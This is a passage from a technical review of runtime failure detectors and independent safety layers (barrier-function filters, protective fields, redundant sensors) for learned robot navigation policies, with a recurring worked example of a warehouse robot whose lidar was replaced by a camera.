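Pham and colleagues built a guard, a program that uses depth and movement history to check every forward step before the agent takes it. The guard needs no training and does not read the policy's scores.

1. It vetoes the step if an earlier forward step from the same position and heading moved the agent less than 1 cm.
2. It also vetoes the step if the current depth images show that less than 5 cm of clearance would remain afterwards.
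3. After a veto, it checks headings 15 degrees apart, up to 90 degrees to either side, and turns to the nearest one with room for two steps.
4. It takes one step in that direction, subject to the same checks, and returns control to the policy.

The depth check could trap an agent in a narrow space, so after the check vetoes three steps in a row or twelve in one run, the guard starts allowing steps that fail it. This is reasonable in a simulator, but a robot near people should stop and call for help instead.

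These are the results for five agents with blocking on:

| Agent | Success, without → with guard | Success with no contact | Blocked steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 50.5% → 57.4% | 29.1% → 39.2% | 18.1 → 3.2 |
| ETPNav | 41.5% → 52.2% | 28.3% → 37.9% | 21.1 → 3.0 |
| OmniNav | 31.4% → 60.7% | 16.2% → 27.0% | 18.7 → 7.1 |
| StreamVLN | 27.7% → 50.1% | 22.8% → 29.7% | 201.5 → 6.8 |
| CMA | 12.1% → 24.7% | 9.3% → 12.7% | 299.8 → 6.3 |

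The guard removed 62% to 98% of the blocked steps and raised every agent's success rate. With sliding on, it did not change the success rate of the four agents tested, but it raised the share of runs that succeeded without contact by 4.1 to 12.4 percentage points.

Blocking raised success mostly by freeing stuck agents, which had already hit something, so the share of successful runs that included contact rose for three of the five agents. For OmniNav, it rose from 48% to 56%. The number of separate contacts also rose for three agents, because the guard tends to break one long push into several short ones.

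In tests on ETP-R1, the movement-history veto alone raised success to 57.6% but left contact-free success at 29.1%, the same as with no guard. The depth veto alone raised contact-free success to 39.2%, as much as the full guard did. Contact-free success reached 61.3% when the guard could use the simulator's own map of where the agent can move, so better detection of the first contact would help most.

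Pham and colleagues did not change any agent's sensor, so applying their results to a sensor change is an inference. Policy scores would probably still predict contact poorly, since there is no reason to expect a new sensor to improve them. The depth veto may not remain effective. It used simulated depth cameras with a 360-degree view, and if the warehouse robot's guard used the same converted camera data as its policy, a box recorded as 10 m of free floor would pass the clearance check.

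Checking movement history doesn't require a range sensor, but it does require a reliable way to tell whether the robot moved. The simulator supplied exact positions, whereas a real robot's wheels can spin while it is stuck against a box, so the wheel readings show movement. The engineer should therefore add a bumper sensor or a check on motor current. Pham and colleagues have not tried the guard on a real robot.

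### Plans that keep changing

Another approach is to compare a policy's output with its output a moment earlier. This suits generative policies, which sample a sequence of future moves from a learned distribution, carry out the first few, and then plan again. Consecutive plans overlap in time, and in normal operation they should roughly agree. A robot whose plans alternate between passing a pallet on the left and on the right may well hit it.

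Sentinel, the monitor that Agia and colleagues built, samples many plans at each step and measures how much the overlapping parts have changed:

η = Σ D( P_i , P_{i+1} )

Sentinel measures the statistical distance D between P_i and P_{i+1}, the distributions of the overlapping moves in two consecutive rounds of planning. It compares whole distributions because two single plans may differ by chance when left and right are both good choices. It raises an alarm when the total distance η exceeds a conformal threshold set on successful runs.

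With the unfamiliar boxes, this check detected 99% of failures and wrongly flagged 7% of successes, whereas the image-comparison detectors flagged every success. But the check works only if failure makes the policy erratic. In tests where the policy mostly failed in a steady way, for example by stalling or drifting off, the check detected just 44% of failures.

Sentinel therefore has a second monitor, a general-purpose vision-language model that assesses from video whether the robot is making progress on the task. Together, the two monitors detected 93% of those failures and raised the false-alarm rate by 7%. In 20 real runs with a robot pushing a chair, they detected all ten failures and gave one false alarm.

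The vision-language model GPT-4o took 14 s on average to respond, during which the warehouse robot would travel almost 17 m. Agia and colleagues use the model only for failures that don't need a fast reaction. A navigating robot can check progress with less computation by measuring whether the distance to its goal is shrinking. This check would detect a robot stuck in front of an imaginary wall, but it would miss one driving towards an undetected box, because the distance to the goal keeps shrinking until the collision.

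The warehouse policy returns one command at a time, so it has no overlapping plans to compare. The engineer could watch for commands that swing back and forth, but nobody has shown that this works as well as comparing plans.

### A policy that is confidently wrong

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a system that reduces false alarms by requiring two kinds of evidence. It calculates one score from the observation and another from the planned actions.

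The observation score comes from two small networks that take the policy's internal summary of its images as input. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained on data from successful runs to reproduce the first one's output. The score is the size of the difference between their outputs, which is usually small for familiar images and larger for unfamiliar ones.

The action score measures the entropy of a batch of sampled plans, or how widely they scatter across the possible moves. Entropy is more useful here than variance. If half the plans form a tight group passing left of an obstacle and the other half form one passing right, the variance is large but the entropy stays fairly low.

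FIPER sums each score over a recent window and raises an alarm only if both sums are above their thresholds at the same time. It sets the thresholds from 10 to 50 successful runs. Römer and colleagues tested the rule on five tasks in which robots sort, stack, push or fold things, and compared it with an alarm that needs only one high score. The table averages their results for three ways of setting the threshold:

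| Threshold | Failures detected, both high | Failures detected, either high | Successes left alone, both high | Successes left alone, either high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, varies during the run | 72% | 98% | 84% | 18% |
| Conformal, constant | 59% | 93% | 87% | 43% |
| Simple percentile at each step | 91% | 100% | 65% | 5% |

Requiring both scores to be high prevents many false alarms, but it misses failures in which the two are never high together. Depending on the threshold, 9% to 34% of failures triggered the either-score alarm but not FIPER's for this reason. Failures of a confidently wrong policy should be among them, since its plans agree with each other.

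The warehouse robot shows what this could mean after a sensor change. Suppose its policy did produce a batch of plans at each step. These are the scores one would expect:

| Situation | Observation score | Action score | Alarm, both high | Alarm, either high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe depth noise, plans scatter | high | high | yes | yes |
| New type of rack, robot passes safely | high | low | no | yes (false alarm) |
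| Uncovered directions filled with 10 m, robot steers steadily into a rack | high | low | no | yes |
| Box too close to measure, filled with 10 m, robot drives straight on | low | low | no | no |

The new type of rack is harmless and the filled directions cause a crash, but both give the same pair of scores. FIPER ignores this pattern, so it avoids the false alarm but misses the crash. The either-score alarm detects the crash but would stop the robot at every new rack. Neither rule detects the box, because both the readings and the plans look normal.

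Where a failure could endanger people, Römer and colleagues recommend, as an alternative, an alarm that either score can trigger. Such an alarm seems right for the first weeks after a sensor change, when unfamiliar readings are likely and nobody yet knows which are harmless.

FIPER's formal guarantee doesn't settle the choice, because it comes from the conformal thresholds and so limits only false alarms.

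### Comparing results with a proven bound

Harm eventually shows up in results, whatever caused it. Farid and colleagues built their 2021 detector on this. They give each run a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a failed grasp and 0 for a successful one. For the drone, the cost is

C = max(0, 1 − d_min / d_limit)

where d_min is the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle and d_limit is a chosen safe distance, so near misses count as well as collisions.

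Training produces both a policy and an upper bound B on its average cost under training conditions. The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that limits how much worse a trained network can do on new cases than on its training examples. In their experiments, B held with 99% confidence. After n runs in the new conditions with an average cost of C̄, the detector calculates

p ≤ exp( −2n (C̄ − B)² )

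whenever C̄ is above B. This p limits the chance of seeing such a high average cost if the new conditions were no worse than the old ones. The detector raises an alarm when the limit falls below 5%.

Suppose the warehouse robot's proven bound is one collision in ten runs, so B = 0.1. If it collides in four of its first ten runs with the new camera, the limit on p is exp(−1.8) ≈ 0.17 and there is no alarm. Five collisions in those ten runs would lower the limit to exp(−3.2) ≈ 0.04 and raise an alarm. The formula is conservative because it holds for any cost between 0 and 1. For a plain count of collisions, the engineer can use the binomial distribution, which puts the probability of four or more collisions in ten runs at 1.3%. If the observed collision rate has doubled to 20%, the binomial test needs about 40 runs to raise an alarm and the general formula needs about 150.

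In one simulated test, Farid and colleagues made a harmless change to the obstacle layout, one that barely affected the drone's average cost. The cost-based detector flagged 0.1% of the test batches, while a common method based on the policy's highest output probability flagged 100% and a similar method flagged 98.6%. On the real drone, the cost-based detector flagged the strongest wind, about 5 m/s, within ten flights, but it needed more than ten to flag narrower gaps between obstacles.

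A second version of the detector outputs one of three results: "worse than training", "no worse", or "unknown". The user can limit how often either of the first two is wrong. These limits don't guarantee against missed failures, because "unknown" never counts as a mistake, and a detector that always returned "unknown" would meet both limits. The robot should therefore resume normal work only after a "no worse" result, not merely because there is no alarm.

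The formula works regardless of why the cost rose, so it should also apply to a new sensor, although Farid and colleagues didn't test one. But the cost is hard to measure. They suggest using the smallest reading from the robot's own depth sensor. If the warehouse robot did this with its new camera, the run in which the camera recorded the box as 10 m away would count as perfectly safe. After a sensor change, the cost has to come from another source, such as a bumper, a count of protective stops triggered by a separate scanner, or a human observer.

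A robot's own record of success can be wrong too. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, simulated a pair of robot arms passing a cube and inserting a peg, with a simple check that declared success from the arms' joint data. Of 500 declared successes in each task, 238 were false for the cube and 159 for the peg. Bedi then trained detectors to find the false ones:

| Task | Found from joint data | Found from the final camera image |
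|---|---|---|
| Passing a cube | 97% | 99% |
| Inserting a peg | 65% | 94% |

Bedi thinks the joint-data figures are too optimistic, because the detector relied on differences in joint speed of about one part in a thousand, which sensor noise on a real robot would hide. These results concern robot arms, but a navigating robot that has lost track of its position can make the same kind of mistake and record an arrival while standing in the wrong aisle. The engineer should check a sample of recorded arrivals by some other means before using them as evidence that the new camera works.

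### Predicting a crash before it happens

A detector based on results needs some bad results before it can detect a failure. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) instead trained a network to predict during flight whether a drone will crash, using its last four depth images. The images arrive at 20 per second and the drone needs about half a second to stop, so a useful warning has to come at least ten images before the crash.

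The training data came from 20,000 simulated obstacle layouts and included many crashes. PAC-Bayes theory again supplies a bound, this time on how often the predictor is wrong:

| Obstacles | Policy crashes, simulation | Proven bound on prediction errors | Errors in simulation | Errors on the real drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placed at random | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Hidden behind others | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |

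The predictor made three errors on the real drone, all of them false alarms. It stopped the drone in all 11 flights that would have crashed, which Farid and colleagues confirmed by repeating those flights without the predictor. However, a predictor that misses 24% of crashes could still catch 11 out of 11.

A bound on total errors can be misleading when crashes are rare. If a robot crashes in 1% of runs, a predictor that never raises an alarm is wrong only 1% of the time. The 2022 work also gives separate bounds for missed crashes and false alarms, and lets the user give missed crashes more weight in training. The separate bounds depend on enough examples of runs with and without crashes. For a policy that succeeds in 99.9% of runs, collecting enough crashes may take a very large number of simulated runs.

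The guarantee holds only if new layouts come from the same distribution as the training layouts and the depth images are of the same kind. Extending it to other layout distributions remains future work. If the warehouse engineer trained such a predictor on lidar scans and then ran it on converted camera data, the guarantee would no longer apply. The predictor would also miss any obstacle, such as a box, that the policy misses because it is absent from the scan. An engineer can retrain the predictor with simulated images from the new camera, but the guarantee then covers the real camera only to the extent that the simulated images resemble the real ones.

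### Activity inside the network

The last source of evidence is the network's activations, the numbers its layers pass to each other. They contain more information than the final command does. For example, the activations might encode an obstacle even when the command is to drive on.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to robot arms that follow written instructions. Each activation mixes many things, which makes it hard to interpret on its own. The paper's method, MIND, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Many of these entries, called features, each match one recognisable thing, such as "the gripper is near the bowl" or "the gripper is about to close". MIND keeps a feature's name only if it also fits runs that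 were not used to choose it.

During a task, MIND records which named features are active, for how long, and how often they switch on and off. It computes a failure score as a weighted sum of these records. Ahmed and colleagues fitted the weights on successful and failed runs, so MIND, unlike FIPER, needs examples of failure. Because the score is a sum, MIND can also list the features that raised it. If "about to close" is active while "near the bowl" is not, the arm is probably closing its gripper too early.

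They compared this with a monitor that uses all the raw activations. For one policy, π0.5, on four simulated tasks, the results were:

| | Named features | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Failures detected | 99% | 95% |
| Successful runs with a false alarm | 3% | 6% |
| Typical delay after the failure began | 10 steps | 25 steps |

The AUROC values are too close to tell apart. The lower false-alarm rate and shorter delay would be more useful in practice, but even with a delay of ten steps, the alarm usually comes after the policy has started to fail.

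On a real arm, neither monitor's main version was distinguishable from guessing. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the operator stopping each failing attempt after about two seconds, which left few frames of failure to learn from. A variant chosen in advance did better on one task, detecting 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm. The explanations, which were short notes a language model wrote from the feature records, were weaker than the alarms. They named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 simulated cases for another policy, OpenVLA, and in 3 of 8 on the real arm.

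Nobody has shown that monitoring a policy's activations works for navigation or after a sensor change. It might help when the policy detects an obstacle but doesn't react to it, for example if its feature for "obstacle ahead" is active while the robot keeps its speed. It can't help when a box is too close for the camera to measure, because the scan is then the same as it would be without the box, and identical scans produce identical activations, unless the policy has a memory of earlier frames that showed the box.

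## Independent safety layers that can stop the robot

An alarm prevents harm only if something acts on it in time. A safety layer is a component outside the policy that can change or veto its commands, like the guard Pham and colleagues used to block forward steps. It usually sits between the policy and the motors and checks only whether a command would bring the robot too close to something. After a sensor change, its usefulness depends mostly on the source of its distance measurements.

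### Bumpers, fields, speed limits and filters

| Layer | What it measures | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper | contact | cuts the drive | acts only after contact |
| Protective laser field | distance, ideally with its own scanner | stops the robot when something enters a zone | glass, and objects outside the scan plane |
| Speed limit tied to observed space | free distance in the direction of travel | lowers the top speed | a fill value counts as free space |
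| Mathematical filter | distance to nearby obstacles | makes the smallest change that keeps a gap | any distance that is too long |

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 s and braking at 1.5 m/s², needs

d_stop = 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.05 m

At full speed, the protective field therefore has to reach 1.05 m ahead of this robot, plus a margin. At 0.5 m/s it needs only 0.18 m. A field that was always long enough for full speed would stop the robot at doorways, so some systems can switch between fields of different lengths as the speed changes. These include Nav2, the navigation software on many ROS robots.

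A sensor change can stop a safety zone from triggering. The warehouse robot's new camera can't measure anything within 0.45 m at full resolution. If the camera is flush with the bumper and the slow-speed zone is 0.3 m long, the camera can't detect anything in the zone, so the zone never triggers. The engineer should make every zone longer than the sensor's minimum distance.

A bumper has no such blind zone, but it triggers braking only after contact. With a switch delay of 0.05 s, a robot moving at 0.3 m/s travels another 4.5 cm after contact, which thick foam can absorb. At 1.5 m/s it travels another 0.83 m. A bumper is therefore a last resort for slow robots, though it works even when every distance reading is wrong.

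Nav2 also offers protective fields in software. ROS's *nav2 collision monitor* describes zones that stop or slow the robot when more than a set number of sensor points appear inside them, and a mode that slows it when a collision is seconds away. Nav2's *Collision Monitor* explains that the monitor bypasses the map and the planners, but it still depends on sensor data. It is ordinary software and lacks the certification that rules for machines near people may require.

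The example in Nav2's *Using Collision Monitor* has a laser scanner as its only source and a timeout of 5 s. ROS's *Class CollisionMonitor* defines this timeout as the maximum time that data count as valid. If the scanner stops sending data, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s could travel 7.5 m before the last scan expires. An engineer who copies the example should shorten the timeout to a few scan intervals.

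A speed limit tied to observed space turns the stopping formula around. If the sensors vouch for a free distance D, the highest safe speed is

v_max = −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2aD)

With the same braking and delay, the robot can travel at up to 0.96 m/s when it has observed 0.5 m of floor, and it can't move when it has observed none. PX4, an open-source flight controller for drones, has a related rule in its *Collision Prevention* feature, which divides the surroundings into 36 sectors and records either a distance or the absence of data for each. By default, the drone doesn't move in directions without sensor coverage. A converter that writes 10 m into uncovered directions would defeat this rule.

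A safety layer can also be inactive without anyone noticing. In the forum thread *PX4 Vision*, a user reported that collision prevention did not seem to work. A reply explained that a new default flight mode sent acceleration commands, which collision prevention did not yet support. The current documentation describes different settings, but the case is a good reason to test the safety layer after every software update.

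### How a barrier function limits speed

The mathematical filters in recent robot studies mostly use a control barrier function, written h. In its simplest form, h is the margin to the nearest obstacle:

h = d − d_min

where d is the distance and d_min the required gap. The robot is safe while h is zero or more. The filter accepts a command if h shrinks no faster than a constant α times h:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

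When the robot drives straight at a stationary obstacle, h shrinks at the robot's speed v, so the rule becomes

v ≤ α(d − d_min)

With a required gap of 0.5 m and α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s when it is 1.5 m away, up to 0.1 m/s at 0.6 m, and not at all at 0.5 m. If it always drives at the limit, its margin beyond the required gap shrinks from h₀ as h₀e^(−αt), halving every 0.69 s but never reaching zero. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) gives the general version for any robot whose motion depends linearly on its command.

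If the policy's command breaks the rule, the filter substitutes the nearest command that satisfies it. Suppose the policy commands a legged robot to walk forward at 1 m/s, and an obstacle stands 0.6 m away, 45 degrees to the left. The command has a component of 0.71 m/s towards the obstacle, but the limit is 0.1 m/s. The filter removes the excess, which leaves 0.57 m/s forward and 0.43 m/s to the right. The robot steps around the obstacle instead of stopping. A wheeled robot that can't move sideways has fewer options, so it will stop more often.

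The simple rule assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Following v = αh requires a deceleration of αv. At 1.2 m/s and α = 1 per second, this is 1.2 m/s², which is within the warehouse robot's braking limit of 1.6 m/s². At α = 2 per second, the robot would need 2.4 m/s², which exceeds that limit, so it would overshoot into the required gap.

Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026), in *Layered Safety*, found a similar limit when they rolled balls at a four-legged robot. The simple filter avoided 90% of single balls at 1.0 m/s but only 30% at 1.5 m/s. It reacts only to the present moment, and dodging fast balls required more speed than the robot had. With a planning stage in front of the filter, the robot avoided 100% of single balls at both speeds, but it was still hit in 20% of trials with three balls at once.

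*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a run on a real robot in which the barrier value briefly fell below its limit of zero and the physical margin prevented a collision. The required gap should therefore include room for such errors.

### One wrong distance, two failures

Suppose a shiny box stands 0.6 m in front of the warehouse robot. A correct reading permits an approach at 0.1 m/s. If the camera gets no depth from the box and the converter writes 10 m, the filter permits

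v ≤ 1 × (10 − 0.5) = 9.5 m/s

This limit is above the robot's top speed of 1.2 m/s, so it has no effect. The policy receives the same 10 m reading and commands full speed, and the robot hits the box half a second later. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both the policy and the component meant to protect against it.

The filter's proof remains valid throughout. It guarantees only that the margin calculated from the distance the filter receives won't fall below zero, and that margin is 9.5 m. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) notes more generally that classical barrier filters implicitly assume full perception of the surroundings.

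Processing can lose an obstacle even when the sensor detects it. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared maps with overhead video of a ball rolling past. A map of the raw lidar points covered only 11% of the cells that obstacles actually occupied. Their full method, which smooths the points and keeps a cell marked as occupied until there is strong evidence that it is empty, covered 98%.

Dean and colleagues proposed a remedy for measurement errors with a known upper bound ε. For a straight approach, their condition reduces to

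v ≤ α(d − ε − d_min)

Allowing for an error of up to 5 cm lowers the speed limit at a measured distance of 0.6 m from 0.1 to 0.05 m/s. This works for ordinary noise, but to cover the missed box, the error bound ε would have to be 9.4 m, and the robot could then never approach a surface measured at less than 9.9 m. The theory also assumes that each measurement corresponds to only one state of the world, which is false when a missed box and an empty hall produce the same array.

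*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) reports tests of a related filter on a four-legged robot that had the correct positions of two obstacles but a wrong estimate of its own. The estimate understated the distance travelled by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot collided in 3 of 10 trials with an ordinary barrier filter and in none of 10 with a filter that accounted for the size of the error. The second filter's added safety term is a trained network, so the filter has no formal guarantee, and ten trials can't rule out a collision rate of 26%.

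*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that a suitably strengthened filter stays safe under small errors, but warns that strengthening it too much makes the commands fluctuate sharply. These methods can handle a camera that is a few centimetres off, but not obstacles the camera misses.

### A humanoid among ladders and hanging tubes

Compton, Olkin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models*, put a barrier filter on a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, with a learned navigation policy. The filter works in four steps:

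1. It removes the ground from a cloud of measured points and marks the rest on a flat grid with 5 cm cells.
2. It enlarges each obstacle by the robot's radius.
3. It solves Poisson's equation over the free cells, which gives a smooth h that is zero at the obstacles and positive between them.
4. It changes the policy's velocity as little as possible to satisfy the barrier rule, with α = 0.75 per second.

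Compton and colleagues used ten pairs of start and goal positions in each of three settings, and ran every pair with and without the filter:

| Obstacles | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter | Mean time, no filter | Mean time, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid, like those in training | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.9 s | 6.7 s |
| Ladders with protruding cardboard tubes | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7.5 s | 11.0 s |
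| Thin tubes hanging at head height | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5.5 s | 6.9 s |

The robot reached its goal in all 60 runs, including the six with a collision. McNemar's test on the 20 pairs with unfamiliar obstacles gives p = 2/2⁶ ≈ 0.03, which is reasonable evidence that the filter helped. Twenty runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of 14%. The obstacles in these tests were stationary, and Compton and colleagues used only the simple, reactive stage that had trouble with fast balls.

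The policy uses a 3D lidar and a downward-facing depth camera. The filter probably uses the same lidar. Its description mentions only "the point cloud" without naming a sensor, but Compton and colleagues took the filter from Yamaguchi and colleagues, who ran it on the same model of humanoid with only the built-in lidar.

If so, the lidar must have detected the ladders and tubes, since the filter could not have avoided them otherwise. The policy therefore received data on them but did not respond well enough, and the filter corrected its mistake. The experiment did not include obstacles missing from the lidar data.

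The filter can't stop the robot from walking into a glass pane that returns no points, because the pane isn't on the filter's grid. In one trial, Compton and colleagues covered a glass door and window with cardboard because the robot might have tried to walk through them.

### SAFTER and unfamiliar layouts

A robot can satisfy the barrier rule now and still be unable to stop in time. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) addresses this with a filter that checks at every step whether the robot could still brake safely. The filter predicts a stop over the next 4 s and compares 20 moments along it with 120 lidar beams, for a total of 2,400 checks. It combines these with checks on the current distance, the command limits and the end of the stop into one number, which serves as h. A formula then gives the corrected command directly. This takes 2.5 ms, compared with 30.5 ms for a solver that handles every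 condition separately.

The filter is also active during training, so the policy learns from the corrected commands. Cinun and Hu tested a simulated four-legged robot on three layouts absent from training. The first had more obstacles, the second narrower passages, and the third new obstacle shapes and still tighter gaps. The times are averages over successful runs:

| Change in layout | Success, no filter | Success, present distance only | Success, SAFTER | Time, present distance only | Time, SAFTER |
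|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 34.2% | 69.0% | 98.8% | 26.9 s | 30.7 s |
| Medium | 20.8% | 48.4% | 88.6% | 24.8 s | 28.1 s |
| Large | 17.4% | 33.8% | 61.4% | 25.9 s | 29.4 s |

Looking ahead made successful trips take 13% to 14% longer, a modest increase given the higher success rates. In 30 trials on each of two real layouts, SAFTER succeeded 73.3% of the time on the first and 76.7% on the second, compared with 63.3% and 16.7% for the best alternative on each. Only the difference on the second layout is clearly larger than chance would explain.

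SAFTER never timed out in the simulated tests, so every failure was a collision, a fall or contact with the boundary wall. These failures ended 38.6% of runs in the hardest layout, even with the filter on. The filter's proof applies to a simplified robot in continuous time, but the real filter updates only ten times a second. Cinun and Hu also exclude hidden obstacles, moving obstacles absent from the model, arbitrary lidar noise and errors in how the legs follow commands. They don't report which of these gaps caused the failures.

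The result also depended heavily on the policy. In one version, training ignored how the filter changes each command, and success in the hardest layout fell from 61.4% to 6.2%, even though the filter stayed the same. In another version, the policy no longer lost reward when the filter corrected it, and success rose to 76.2%. A filter tested with one policy may therefore not protect the robot equally well after retraining.

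SAFTER uses the same lidar as the policy to measure distances, and it treats only valid returns as obstacles. A missing return does not restrict the robot, even if no converter has replaced it with 10 m. With the warehouse robot's camera, a filter of this kind would have no obstacles in 270 of its 360 directions.

### When stopping is unsafe

*Physical AI* lists a fallback among the requirements of a safety filter, for cases where the filter's calculation finds no acceptable command. A slow wheeled robot can usually brake and call for help, but other machines need to perform a manoeuvre.

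A drone can hover, but not instantly, and it stays exposed to wind and a draining battery. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, simulated a drone that began responding to a command after 0.24 s and then followed it with a lag of 0.5 s. If it is flying at 1.36 m/s when ordered to hover, it drifts about 1 m. Lee's safety layer stores depth measurements for 15 s, limits movement outside the camera's 73-degree view, and backs the drone away from obstacles along the path it just flew. The drone can retrace that path without a rear view because the path was clear moments earlier, although a person could have stepped into it since.

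Across 180 paired missions in simulated forests, this layer cut crashes from 72.2% to 22.2% and raised success from 21.1% to 52.2%, but timeouts rose from 2.8% to 23.3%. In a pilot test of the layer's first version, 10 of the 11 crashes happened while the layer was flying the drone, mostly into obstacles beside or behind the camera, so a fallback manoeuvre needs the same testing as the policy it replaces.

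Cutting motor power on a stairway can make a legged robot fall. The filter of Compton and colleagues instead sends a lower velocity to a separate walking controller, which keeps balancing the robot. But a flat grid with the ground removed probably doesn't show the drop at the edge of a stair, so a sideways correction could be dangerous there. A sensible fallback might be to finish the current step and then stand on the nearest landing.

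A robot can't stop halfway through some movements. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a four-legged robot had to jump a 25 cm gap. A safety filter that only avoided danger rarely let it complete the jump. A filter that also required the robot to land safely and stay safe afterwards had a significantly higher success rate over 1,000 simulated runs. *FAITH* (2026) covers situations where no safe action is left, such as when a humanoid is falling after a hard push. Its filter is then designed to minimize predicted harm. The hardware demonstrations were qualitative, so they don't show how often this works.

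A car that brakes suddenly in a traffic lane can cause a crash behind it. If two cars travel at 25 m/s and brake equally hard, the following driver needs a gap of at least 37.5 m if they take 1.5 s to react. It is often better to slow down gradually and pull over, but this requires working side and rear sensors. A road vehicle therefore needs enough independent sensing to finish the manoeuvre after its main sensor fails.

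### Adding a second kind of sensor

None of the three filtered policies clearly had an independent sensor behind its filter:

| System | Policy's distance sensors | Filter's distance source |
|---|---|---|
| Compton and colleagues | lidar and depth camera | point cloud, probably from the same lidar |
| Cinun and Hu | lidar | the same lidar |
| Lee | depth camera | the same camera, with memory |

A second sensor helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose a lidar misses 5% of obstacles, an ultrasonic sensor misses 10%, and the robot stops when either detects something. If the misses are unrelated, both sensors miss only 0.5% of obstacles. But if neither sensor can detect 1% of all obstacles, perhaps because they hang above both fields of view, the combined miss rate is about 1.4%. Most of that comes from the shared weakness, so a more accurate lidar would hardly reduce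 it.

If the robot stops whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, the sensors' false alarms also add up. If the lidar causes one false stop an hour and the ultrasonic sensor causes three, the robot makes about four false stops an hour. Requiring both sensors to agree would remove most of these, but the robot would then fail to stop for any obstacle that either sensor misses. PX4 takes the more cautious option and uses the smallest distance when several sensors cover one direction. This prevents a fill value of 10 m from one sensor from hiding a nearer obstacle that another detects, provided the software first removes the zeros that mark failed pixels, which would otherwise count as the smallest distance. A direction with no valid reading from any sensor should count as unobserved.

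The simplest second sensor for the warehouse robot is the old lidar, if spare units still exist. The lidar would be kept for protective stops and would detect a tall box that is too close for the camera, while the camera would detect low boxes from further away. Neither would detect a low box 0.4 m ahead, because it is below the lidar's scan plane and inside the camera's minimum distance. A short memory like Lee's can cover this case, because the camera measured the box before the robot got so close, but the robot may also stop for a box somebody has just removed. The memory would not include a box placed that close while the robot was parked, so only the bumper could detect it.

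A test on a closed floor can show whether the layer is independent. The engineer sets every distance in the policy's input to 10 m and drives slowly towards a foam box. If the layer has its own source of distances, the robot stops. The engineer then restores the policy's input, covers the layer's sensor and commands the robot forward. The robot should not move.

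## Changing sensors on machines that work around people

Foam boxes are a poor substitute for people. People move, reflect light differently from day to day, and expect the robot to stop. Around them, the warehouse robot also has to react to legs, to somebody lying on the floor, and to a worker who steps out from behind a rack.

### What people add to the problem

A 2D lidar near the floor detects an adult only as two legs. A shin is about 10 cm wide, and the warehouse policy receives one distance per degree, so at 5 m each leg accounts for only one or two of its 360 inputs. The lidar also measures the distance to the shin, but a shoe can stick out 15 cm further, which uses up most of the 0.2 m margin in the robot's stopping distance.

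A person lying down may be entirely below the scan plane. ISO 3691-4, the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, uses two test cylinders to represent people. One stands upright like a leg, 70 mm wide and 400 mm tall. The other lies across the truck's path like a body, 200 mm thick and 600 mm long. A scanner 150 mm above the floor can detect both, but one at 300 mm scans above the lying cylinder.

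A camera has different blind spots. Suppose a level camera is mounted 1.2 m up a mast and has a vertical field of view of 42 degrees. At a distance of 0.5 m, it sees nothing lower than 1.2 − 0.5 tan 21° ≈ 1.0 m, so a child a metre tall can stand there without appearing in the image.

Dark clothing shortens the range of any sensor that relies on its own reflected light. If a surface fills the beam, the strength of the echo is proportional to the surface's reflectivity ρ and falls with the square of the distance, so the greatest distance at which the sensor can detect it follows

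R_max ∝ √ρ

A lidar that detects white card (80% reflective) at up to 10 m would detect a fabric that reflects 5% at up to 10 × √(5/80) = 2.5 m. Beyond that, the lidar gives no reading, and the converter may treat the missing reading as 10 m of free floor. The engineer can't pick out the worst fabrics by eye, because some black dyes reflect infrared well and others don't.

At 2.5 m, the robot can still stop for a person who is standing still, but perhaps not for one who is walking towards it. From 1.2 m/s, it takes 1.0 s and 0.95 m to stop. A person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers another 1.6 m in that second, so the robot has to react at 2.55 m. If a worker steps out from behind a rack only 0.6 m ahead, a robot travelling at full speed cannot stop in time, whatever sensor it has, so it has to pass the ends of racks at 0.8 m/s or less.

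People also change their behaviour as they get used to a robot. If workers step in front of it 20 times a day and it fails to react once in 1,000 times, it fails about once every 50 days. If a year without incidents makes them careless and they step in front of it 100 times a day, it fails about once every 10 days, although the robot has not changed. A sensor swap makes this worse because the robot looks the same. Workers who learned that it stops when they approach from the side will keep approaching from the side, even though the new camera only faces forward. The engineer should tell them what has changed, mark the robot visibly, and assume that some people will miss both the message and the marking.

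### When a sensor swap counts as a substantial modification

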